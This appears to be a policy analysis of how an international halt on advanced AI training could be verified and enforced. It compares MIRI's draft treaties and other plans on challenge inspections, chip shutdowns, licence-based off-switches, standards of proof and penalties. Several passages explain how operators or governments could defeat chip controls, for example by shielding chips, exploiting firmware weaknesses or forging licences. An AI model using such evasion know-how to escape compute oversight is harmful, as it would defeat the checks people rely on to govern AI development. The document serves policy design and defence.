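| Who picks the inspectors | Both sides approve them | Both sides approve them | The Director-General |
| Yearly limit per country | 20 | 20 | None |

If the book draft adopted the chemical weapons rule, 12 of its 15 council members would have to object to stop an inspection. If the report draft adopted it, neither of the two council members could vote when one accused the other, so the inspection would always go ahead. This would amount to inspection on demand, with the limit of 20 a year as the main protection against harassment. That may be more than either country would accept, though it is close to what Washington and Moscow accepted for their missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the chemical weapons procedure as their model but don't explain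 why they reversed its voting rule.

### Why nobody has used it

A better voting rule wouldn't guarantee that any state would request an inspection. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, even though some suspected violations. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical weapons material but never asked for an inspection.

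One likely reason is that a request must include the information behind it. Greengarden cites Jonathan Tucker, an arms control expert, who suggested that Washington didn't want to reveal its intelligence on Iran. The accuser also risks a retaliatory request. And if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can present the visit as proof of innocence, even if other governments still have doubts. Tucker warned that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political weight the first request will carry and the more proof people will expect from the accuser.

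States have found less confrontational ways to investigate. The OPCW lists special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, which states arranged as each case arose. These missions mostly investigated the use of chemical weapons or threats to use them. After an attack, investigators can start with victims, witnesses and often residue in the soil. AI inspectors would more often need to enter a site on suspicion alone, because a secret training run harms nobody at the time and leaves nothing outside the building.

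The obstacles that Greengarden describes would probably be greater for AI. Under the report draft, an American request to inspect a Chinese site would go to a council on which China sits, so the United States would have to show its evidence directly to China. A retaliatory inspection of a leading AI company could expose commercial and military secrets. But the parties to an AI halt would believe, or at least say, that cheating could kill everyone. That might make them more willing to request inspections than governments have been over chemical weapons, although a government unsure of its evidence would still worry about looking foolish.

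The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. It did not make Syria declare all its weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, and no government requested a challenge inspection while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. Inspectors found the weapons only after he fell, when they had the new authorities' backing. Nobody knows whether a challenge inspection would have found them earlier.

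The inspectors may not be able to move quickly either. OPCW reports that, as of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 parties had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies they could use. Parties are legally required to provide this information, and the treaty was 28 years old. An AI agreement that promises access within 24 hours would need visas, flight clearances and equipment ready before the first suspected violation.

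### North Korea's refusal in 1993

A state can also refuse such a request. In 1992 North Korea opened its declared nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea said it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over a number of years, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for waste from the extraction.

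On February 9, 1993, the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, claiming that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The agency's board looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. In March it announced instead that it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

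The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its departure one day before it was due to take effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production and postponed the question of the two sites. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Scher and colleagues mention the case as an example of governments helping inspectors with intelligence. It also shows that inspectors can do little with even the best intelligence if the host keeps them out. The board resembled the book draft's council in that North Korea could not veto its decisions, so the refusal led to a formal finding within two months. If the board had needed North Korea's consent, as the report draft's council would need China's or America's, Blix's request would have gone no further.

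Even after the finding, inspectors could not enter the two sites, and other governments still didn't know how much plutonium North Korea had. They had to choose between a negotiated freeze that left this question unresolved and a confrontation that might have led to war, and they chose the freeze.

### The clock, and what happens when a visit settles nothing

With a cooperative host, the MIRI procedure could take about a week: five days for clarification, perhaps a day for the council and a day for access. In that time, 10,000 hidden H100s running at half speed could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The procedure is therefore too slow to prevent a run that barely exceeds the cap, but it is fast enough to prevent a much larger one, since even 500,000 hidden chips would need 47 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. This assumes that the first alarm comes near the start of the run and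 that the first inspection gives a clear answer.

The steps without deadlines could take much longer. If a council needs consensus, one member can prolong discussion of a request indefinitely. The book draft has a rule forcing a vote after 24 hours without consensus, but it appears among the rules for changing technical limits, and it is unclear whether it covers inspections. In the North Korean case, 51 days passed between the request and the board's finding, and a delay that long would give the 500,000 chips time to finish their run.

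If the host refuses entry after the council has called for an inspection, it has clearly broken the rule on access. But neither draft treats refusal as an automatic finding of violation or says what the council may infer from it. The worried government must return to the council for that finding, which again takes a majority in the book draft and consensus in the report draft. Under the report draft, a council member that agreed to an inspection and then refused entry could therefore also veto the finding.

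A host is more likely to delay inspectors or grant partial access than to refuse outright, and the drafts provide even less for those cases. They require access to a suspected site without specifying how much. The chemical weapons treaty has rules for this, though they are generous to the host. Greengarden explains that a host that dislikes the proposed boundary of an inspection has 24 hours to suggest another, followed by up to 72 hours of negotiation, after which the host's boundary stands. The host may also remove sensitive papers and equipment. It can therefore hold inspectors up for about four days without breaking any rule. But the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they got, so other governments at least learn that the host stalled. Under the MIRI drafts, inspectors may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, and they are not required to make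 such an assessment. Adding that requirement would be easy and would give the council something to act on when a host grants only partial access.

An inspection that finds no violation may not convince anyone. In January 2017 the chemical weapons inspectors gave Syria ten days' notice of a visit to Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, which their organisation's council had ordered. Syria postponed the visit, citing security. The team arrived on February 25, more than five weeks after the first notice, and did not see every area. Neither that visit nor a second one in November found any sign of a violation. The United States, Britain and France, which all have large intelligence services, were evidently unconvinced, and in April 2018 they fired 76 missiles at the site. Greengarden suggests that Syria may have used the delay to move or hide chemicals, but it is also possible that the inspectors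 were right.

After such a visit, both MIRI drafts allow the worried government to ask for another, but the second visit would need a new vote and would count towards the limit of 20. The drafts don't require the inspectors to state how confident they are, or the council to decide whether the concern is closed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, if the council has not resolved a doubt within 60 days of a request for clarification, the worried state can ask for a special session of all the parties, who may recommend whatever they think appropriate. The report draft has no assembly that could play this role. The book draft has one, but its stated job is to consider compliance matters that the council reports to it, so a state that the council had ignored might never get a hearing.

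A second inspection that found no violation would reassure a worried government only if it avoided the mistakes of the first. That government would therefore want different inspectors, a wider boundary and no advance warning. The drafts, however, let the host reject inspectors, do not define the boundary, and give the host at least a day's notice.

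## Switching chips off when their use cannot be checked

Inspectors may find AI chips without being able to tell what the chips are doing. The seventh article of both MIRI drafts covers this case. If the treaty's technical staff judge that the available methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the hardware off. Inspectors, or a device the staff approve, then check continually that it stays off.

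Unlike a challenge inspection, a shutdown under Article VII requires no evidence against anyone. The chips stay off until the operator makes their work checkable. An operator that stalls by withholding records therefore loses the use of its hardware, whereas a host that delays an inspection keeps its secret a little longer.

It is much easier to confirm that chips are off than to find out what they are computing. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, so inspectors could tell from a power meter whether many of them were running, without seeing code or data. But a shutdown can't undo a training run that has already finished, and the owner could copy the resulting model elsewhere before anyone cut the power.

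Neither draft defines sufficient assurance, so the technical staff would have to decide whether, say, a 5% chance of illegal training was acceptable. A strict standard could shut down many compliant data centres in the first few years. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Until better technology exists, they expect each site will have to either host inspectors at all times or shut down.

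The staff could try milder restrictions first, such as the limits on data flow that block training but leave most everyday use alone. Both drafts also let the staff limit the chips' speed or the number formats they may use.

Baker and colleagues also suggest switching chips off when findings are ambiguous, but only as an emergency measure. A verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand a "precautionary pause" of some or all of the suspect's computing while the investigation continued. Unlike this pause, Article VII applies even if nobody suspects a violation.

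### Who can order a shutdown

In the report draft, the Coalition Technical Body decides whether it has enough assurance, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Either country could therefore block an order to shut down one of its own data centres.

The shutdown rule is still better for the doubting party than the inspection rule, because inspections need both powers to agree, while a shutdown order stands unless one of them objects. A government that wanted to keep suspicious chips running would have to object openly, and its rival would learn something from that. But the draft attaches no consequence to a veto and sets no deadline for the operator to cut the power.

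The report draft also mentions remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips when it can't verify compliance. The council acts by consensus, so it could disable American chips only if the United States agreed. In that case, the US government could usually order the owner to switch them off instead. Remote deactivation would be more useful against an owner who defied the government, or against a country with no seat on the council.

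Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the International Superintelligence Agency makes the assessment, and no single country can veto it. The draft doesn't specify which part of the agency decides. Presumably the technical staff would, under a council that votes by majority. The draft doesn't list remote deactivation among its methods, so the agency would depend on the host country to cut the power. If the host refused, the agency would know it had broken the rule, but the chips would still be running.

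### Starting and pausing training runs

The drafts have separate rules for new training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In both, the country hosting the run must report it in advance, hand over the training code and give the technical staff supervised access to the data. The staff can refuse a run if they don't get enough access.

Under the report draft, American and Chinese inspectors on site must also approve the run in writing, even if a French company is training a model in France. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The draft does not require them to give reasons or meet a deadline.

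Under the book draft, by contrast, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the review as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though the country can appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delays. One notice a month would be enough to hold up a suspicious run indefinitely. Automatic approval matters mainly if the agency is overworked or disorganised, because a run that nobody has examined could then go ahead.

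In the report draft, either power can block a run from starting, but either can also veto a later order to stop it. Inspectors who have doubts should therefore refuse to let the run start.

Under both drafts, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour in a model, the technical body or the agency can order a pause in its training until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, such as all those that use the same method. These orders don't help much with a suspicion that the developer is hiding something, because the evidence for them has to come from monitoring the run.

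They may also come too late. A permitted run of just under 10^24 FLOP would take less than six hours on 100,000 H100s, so staff who checked once a day could miss it. On 1,000 H100s it would take about 23 days. Under the report draft, inspectors could make the smaller cluster a condition of approval, and probably should.

### Emergency changes to the limits

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the caps on training compute, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, by majority in the book draft and by consensus in the report draft. In the report draft, either power could probably veto a change sooner, because all of the technical body's decisions are subject to veto.

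This works better for doubts about whether the limits are low enough than for doubts about a particular country. If researchers discovered a method that made 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as 10^24 had been, the Director-General could lower the cap for everyone the same day.

A smaller limit on undeclared clusters would be harder to apply in 30 days. Countries have 120 days from the start of the treaty to gather their chips into declared sites, and afterwards they update their registers only every 90 days. An emergency change could therefore lapse before owners had moved or even declared the newly covered chips. Neither draft addresses whether the Director-General could renew a change that the council had failed to approve.

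### Off-switches and licences

In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe two ways hardware could make the response automatic, though they leave both out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in the big clusters so that each country could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, all new AI chips could have locks that let them work only while several parties approve.

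The second option relies on licences that run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets another licence. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a post that proposes a similar system, points out that the issuer also learns how many keys it is sending and where. The licences would therefore provide some monitoring as well as control.

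An ordinary off-switch needs a signal, which the owner of a hidden cluster can block by shielding the chips and disconnecting them from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip when approval does not arrive. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling something essential, such as addition or the routing of data.

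To get a licence, a circuit generates a random number, and the owner sends it to whoever authorises the chips. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the next random number will be different.

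An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip, which is much harder than defeating a single circuit. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Scher and Thiergart worried that attackers might extract secret keys from chips and use them to fake a chip's location. Petrie's main design avoids this theft because the chip stores only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

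Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. But in one day, 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform more than 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the cap in the MIRI drafts. To enforce that cap, licences for large clusters would have to last only a few hours, or inspectors would have to check the work as well.

It also matters who must agree to keep chips running or to shut them down. Petrie would require several independent parties to issue licences together, to protect against the theft of a key. If every party must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by not signing. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a shutdown before it can be enforced, which protects a country from a hostile rival. But if the suspect is one of those parties, it can block the shutdown, as it could on the report draft's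 council.

Chips in Plan A's data centres would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China, acting alone, halt their work at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026).

| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order, report draft | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | Chips run |
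| Shutdown order, book draft | The agency, with the host's cooperation | Chips run |
| Remote deactivation, report draft | The United States and China together | Chips run |
| Mutual off-switches | Either power, for the other's clusters | Chips run |
| Licences that need every party's signature | Any one party | Chips stop |

The last two arrangements are much more useful than the first three to a government with an unresolved doubt, because they let it act on its own judgment without winning a vote.

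### Aguirre's hardware limits

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes legal limits of 10^27 FLOP for training an AI system and 10^20 operations per second for running one, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The chips would help enforce these limits. For example, they could block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.

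The essay's *Appendixes* describe a possible scheme in which any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive data on the cluster's use and requests to do more computing. If the governor withheld permission, the work would stop. Daily permissions would be frequent enough to enforce Aguirre's training cap, since 100,000 H100s at half speed would use less than half a percent of the cap in a day.

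Under the plan, the United States government would first ask companies, including foreign ones that use American-made chips, to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. It would urge other countries to do the same, and warn them that it might lift the American pause if they refused. Within about a year, it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chip makers to build in the controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an international agency.

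The hardware would report its use directly to this agency as well as to the chips' custodians. The agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if that became safe. But Aguirre doesn't say whether the agency, or a rival government, could withhold permission from a country under suspicion. If each country ran its own governor, a government that wanted to cheat could approve its own project. The agency might see this in the usage reports, but it would need some other way to stop the chips.

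### What works in 2026

Inspectors could already cut the power to a declared data centre and monitor it. Automatic methods of switching chips off are less developed, and their proponents disagree about how much existing chips can do.

Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already contain what a first version of his system needs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) provides some support for this. It describes a licensing system that manufacturers could deliver through firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and estimates that existing chips might support the system within a year if they have certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have.

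A system that can control an ordinary company may not be able to control a government. Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat a firmware lock through a single weak point. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install the update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls licensing a "pause button", warns that people might forge licences.

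Aguirre compares the controls to the security features in phones, which he says have generally proved quite secure. But Baker and colleagues note that researchers with little money have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

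Petrie's circuits exist only as a design and would have to be built into new chips. The design is aimed mainly at a secret private project with about a billion dollars. Petrie treats a government that openly tries to unlock its own chips as a more ambitious case, but that case matters most if a superpower decides to break the treaty.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on secure controls inside chips and expected these controls to take another two to five years. That estimate is for a state that would face serious consequences if it were caught tampering, so it may be too optimistic for a state that no longer tries to hide its tampering. Manufacturers would then need time to produce new chips or modify old ones. Scher and colleagues hoped that modifying old chips would take one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were.

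Plan A allows for the possibility that the cryptographic controls won't be ready in time. Until they are, according to Astral Codex Ten, data centres could have cruder kill switches or be easy to stop in some other way. A device that cut a building's power might be enough, provided the owner couldn't bypass it without the other side noticing.

### What a shutdown costs

Most chips in a data centre whose use cannot be checked will probably be doing something legal. Shutting down a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost its operator nearly $5 million a day at $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. The firms and hospitals that relied on it might lose more. If every false alarm led to a shutdown, governments would soon come under pressure to accept weaker evidence of compliance.

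The milder restrictions reduce this cost, and so does concentrating chips in sites that inspectors know well. The cost also gives operators a strong reason to install better monitoring. But during the first years of a treaty, an honest operator could lose its business only because the monitoring equipment it needs hasn't been invented yet.

An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys that sign automatic licences would permanently stop the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different countries and, if the network fails, delivering licences by satellite or even on physical storage devices.

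### Military sites and abuse

The report draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This is hard to reconcile with the shutdown rule, which, read strictly, requires a military to turn off its chips if limited access leaves the technical body unsure what they are doing. Scher and colleagues expect council members to work with their armed forces to give the body the information it needs, and they concede that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair. In practice, a government would probably veto the shutdown of a base it considered important.

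A country would have even more reason to reject a switch that a rival controls, because the rival could use it in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Under Plan A, each side could retaliate by switching off the other's chips, which should discourage both from going first. This works only if both countries depend on their chips to a similar degree. A country that depended less on its own chips would lose less from retaliation, so it might go first.

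Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a country's own designated chips issue its licences, while the rival monitors all communication with those chips. The rival could see every licence but couldn't refuse one. A military might accept this, and the rival would get earlier warning of a large hidden project. The arrangement wouldn't let the rival stop that project, so a government that saw something alarming would still need another response.

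Governments could also misuse control over chips within their own countries. Astral Codex Ten reports that several critics called Plan A's rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". It replies that the rules apply mainly to factories, data centres and companies that buy specialised chips, much as drug regulation applies mainly to manufacturers and pharmacies. People could keep their phones and laptops, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of all those in the world. It guesses that the rules might raise AI chip prices by a few percent.

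This is a good answer to the fear that officials will search people's homes, but it is less reassuring about officials who can turn off a company's computers. A government could withhold licences from a political opponent's business and call it a compliance problem. The business would find this hard to contest because it has to prove its innocence. Requiring a foreign government's agreement would make such abuse harder, but it would also slow a justified shutdown.

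### Chips without a switch

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A violator could therefore comply with every shutdown order at its declared sites while secretly training models elsewhere.

Petrie's dead man's switch would help because it works even at unknown sites. If a smuggler stole a million such chips, they would all become useless once their licences ran out. But the design can't affect chips that already exist, including the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken into China.

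New chips should be easier to track. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chip makers to verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Rules like these could help governments ensure that chips with built-in switches replace the old ones. They would not affect a country that makes its own chips without the switches.

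China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips. Petrie would have auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. Auditors could do this only for declared factories, because they would have no samples from a secret one.

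## Who decides that a party has cheated, and what penalties follow

Catching a government cheating doesn't necessarily stop it. In January 1961, while American and Soviet diplomats argued about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" He thought the negotiators worried too much about catching violators and too little about what would happen afterwards. He argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had made the case at greater length in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

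Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that Iklé tried to answer his question, though people tend to remember it as rhetorical. Iklé expected sanctions to worry cautious governments more than reckless ones. He also doubted that the injured country would keep them up for long, because it would have other business with the violator that seemed more important. He thought world opinion would help even less, because the public forgets so quickly.

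That left military responses. The injured country could restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. Iklé thought this was a weak deterrent, because a cheater would gain if it escaped detection and would be no worse off than without a treaty if it were caught. He therefore wanted the injured country to arm itself beyond that level, even at considerable cost.

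A little algebra shows why. Suppose successful cheating is worth G to the cheater. Others detect it with probability p and, having detected it, respond with probability r. The response cancels the gain and imposes an extra cost C. Cheating then pays on average unless

C > G × (1 − pr) ÷ pr

If others merely restore the balance, C is zero, and cheating is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. With a detection probability of 80% and a certain response, the extra penalty needs to be only a quarter of the gain to deter cheating. If others respond to just one detected violation in four, it needs to be four times the gain. Perfect detection would reduce that to three times, while doubling the chance of a response, with detection still at 80%, would reduce it to one and a half times. Better inspectors may therefore add little deterrence if nobody expects the council to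 act.

Iklé's remedy doesn't transfer well to an AI halt. The equivalent of an arms build-up would be a faster race to superintelligence, which the halt is supposed to prevent. If MIRI's account of the danger is right, a country that carried out this threat would suffer as much as the cheater, so the threat isn't very believable. A halt therefore needs penalties that take something away from the cheater without restarting anyone else's AI development. The penalties must also come early, because a government that had built superintelligence and could control it would have little reason to fear sanctions.

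### The penalties in Article XI(3)

The third paragraph of Article XI, nearly identical in the two MIRI drafts, sets out what the Executive Council may do once it determines that a party broke the treaty. The council may require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. It may also take a different action or do nothing.

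Extra monitoring is the easiest of these to justify, since it burdens an innocent party fairly little and may clear up the remaining doubt. Oddly, the council can impose it as a penalty only after ruling that there was a violation, although it would be most useful before then.

The power to take hardware is potentially much stronger, but the drafts don't specify how many chips the violator must surrender, who receives them, or what happens if it refuses. If a country caught with 10,000 hidden chips had to hand over only those chips, it would be about as well off as if it had declared them and then lost them. It might even be better off, because it could have kept a copy of any model it had trained. Under a fixed rule that took five declared chips for every hidden one, it would lose another 50,000 chips, worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. The council could impose such a penalty under either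 draft, but a government thinking about cheating would have no particular reason to expect it.

Sanctions depend on other governments, because the council can only call for them. They can work, and sometimes the prospect of them is enough. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental, although the Security Council had only discussed new ones.

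Protective Actions are an exception, because a party with credible evidence may take them without any finding. The council's recommendation adds legitimacy but isn't required. A government with such evidence could therefore sabotage a Chinese data centre without a council vote, even though requiring an extra camera there as a penalty would need one. Under the drafts, governments should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies.

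Scher and colleagues hope that their timetable of hours and days will be fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they resort to force. But the timetable sets deadlines only for replying to a question and giving access to a suspected site. It sets none for the council to decide whether there was a violation or for the violator to accept a penalty.

There is no scale of penalties either. A government that harasses a whistleblower comes under the same paragraph as one that runs a secret ASI project. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its precedent, sets out escalating responses. Its council can ask a state to put things right by a set date. If the state fails, the parties may suspend some of its rights. They may also recommend collective measures for serious violations and refer the gravest cases to the United Nations.

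Sometimes the violator will be a company whose government didn't know. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires each country to have an agency that penalises people who do banned research, and requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to stop and report it. An accused government could therefore back down by blaming a company and closing the project, without a ruling on whether its ministers had been involved. A government that was involved might do the same, but if the project really ended, other countries would have most of what they wanted.

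The notes to both drafts also suggest that countries could treat a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) argues that anyone designing enforcement for a halt should study the International Criminal Court, including its weaknesses, because it is the leading multilateral body that enforces rules against parties other than states. The court has no police force, and neither the United States nor China has joined it, so it would probably have the least influence over the researchers who mattered most.

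### How sure the council has to be

The drafts require credible information for an inspection request and credible evidence for Protective Actions, but they set no standard of proof for the finding of violation that comes between them. One council member could vote for a finding because a violation seemed more likely than not, while another required near certainty.

The standard of proof could decide a case. In the earlier example, a method that flagged 80% of cheaters and 10% of innocent parties raised the probability of cheating from 5% to about 30%. A second alarm from an independent method of the same quality would raise it to 77%, and a third to 96%. A council that ruled on the balance of probabilities could act after the second alarm, but one that required 95% confidence would have to wait for the third, which might take months or never come.

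The best standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a violator go is k times as bad as punishing an innocent party, the council does the least expected harm by ruling against the accused once the probability of guilt passes 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 10% if letting a violator go is nine times as bad. At 10%, a single alarm is enough to condemn a country, even though about 70% of the countries condemned on that basis would be innocent.

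Someone who expects a hidden ASI project to kill everyone might want a very low standard of proof for cheating. I don't think that risk justifies a low standard for every penalty, because an innocent superpower that lost its chips after one false alarm would probably leave the treaty, which could bring ASI closer.

A sensible council would require less proof to install extra cameras than to confiscate hardware. Criminal courts work this way. Judges at the International Criminal Court can order an arrest on reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, but they can convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. The MIRI drafts could likewise set a separate standard of proof for each penalty.

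The council also has to convince the public and other governments. Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation must strike the public as authoritative and impartial, and Roberts describes how often American evidence has failed to. In the 1980s the Reagan administration couldn't persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. After bombing a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, the Clinton administration struggled to convince critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it.

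Evidence about AI would be even easier to dispute. Most people can understand a photograph of a missile, but few can judge whether a record of network traffic shows an illegal training run.

Other governments also need a reason to care about a violation. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because the cheating didn't threaten them directly. If ASI endangers everyone, any government that believes in the danger should care about cheating anywhere, but a council member that joined the treaty mainly to get access to chips may not believe in it.

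### When the accused has a vote

The report draft's consensus rule also applies to findings, so the council can't rule against the United States or China unless the accused country agrees. Either country can also block a finding against an ally. Article XI(3) would work reasonably well against a mid-sized country that both powers distrusted, but not against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build ASI.

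Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to run parallel efforts at both verification and enforcement, so each government would reach its own verdict on the other and choose its own response. That may be realistic, but the rest of the world would hear contradictory verdicts from two interested parties.

A rule that the accused must stand aside wouldn't help much on a council of two, because the accuser would then decide the case alone. It would be better to let the Coalition Technical Body publish its conclusion about what happened at a site, with neither power able to veto publication. Both would keep their veto over how to respond. At present, each can also veto the technical body's decisions.

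The book draft requires only a majority, so the accused party can't block a finding alone. Assuming a majority means eight of the fifteen members, the accused would need seven of the other fourteen to vote against the finding or abstain. The United States or China might be able to get that many. The draft also lets the agency determine that a declared training run broke the treaty, but it must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. It is unclear whether this determination counts as a finding that can lead to penalties, or whether the council has to vote again.

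A party found to have cheated keeps its seat and can vote on its own penalty. By contrast, the parties to the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the treaty's organisation in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15. Investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons in March 2017. This fairly mild penalty came four years after the attacks.

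Scher and colleagues suggest that their council could pass its recommendations on to the United Nations, as the chemical weapons treaty allows. A substantive Security Council resolution would still need nine of fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions or authorises force. A permanent member accused of cheating could therefore veto sanctions or force against itself.

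No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. Since 2022 it has met to debate every Security Council veto, so the accused would at least have to defend itself in public.

Roberts calls the Security Council the court of last resort for several arms control treaties, and thought in 2001 that its success would depend on whether the major powers saw enough of a stake in those treaties to cooperate. The record since then is not encouraging. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The council could still be useful against a country that has no permanent seat and no protector with one.

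### Three other plans

The other plans have less machinery for judging states. This table compares two of them with the MIRI drafts.

| Plan | Who judges a state | Standard of proof | Penalties for a state | Deadline for a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book draft | Council of 15, by majority | None stated | Those in Article XI(3) | None clearly set |
| Report draft | United States and China, by consensus | None stated | Those in Article XI(3) | None |
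| Compute-cap treaty | Nobody named | None stated | None | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Nobody named | None stated | None | None |

The compute-cap treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil sends suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the governments most likely to be suspected hold vetoes. For disputes between parties, it refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists methods such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration and the courts. The parties have to agree on a method, so an accused government can insist on negotiation and prolong it indefinitely. The parties also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty, but the text gives this conference no power to rule on a violation.

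The treaty leaves most of these questions to an international agency that the parties promise to negotiate. The agency would mainly be responsible for effective enforcement, but its voting rules, standard of proof and penalties are still to be decided. The parties must also negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so the cap could bind its first members long before anyone has the authority to judge them. There is no provision for cases in which nobody can establish the facts.

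Unlike the MIRI drafts, the treaty requires each country to prepare emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. It would also set up a hotline between leaders. These measures would help a willing government deal with a company, or reassure a rival about an accident. A government that had passed such a test would also find it harder to claim that it couldn't stop an illegal run. None of this would help if the government itself were behind the project.

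*A Narrow Path* aims for an international oversight system that doesn't collapse over time, and for a response coordinated among countries rather than imposed by one. According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, enforcement in the first phase would rely on independent national agencies, oversight of companies, and an international treaty. The critique finds the plan's logic clear-headed but says it mostly leaves out political enforcement and incentives.

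Relying on national agencies makes sense against a reckless company, since the agency has legal powers and is close to the evidence. It works much less well against a government's own project. An agency that answers to the suspected government is unlikely to rule against it, and other countries would have little reason to believe the agency if it cleared the government.

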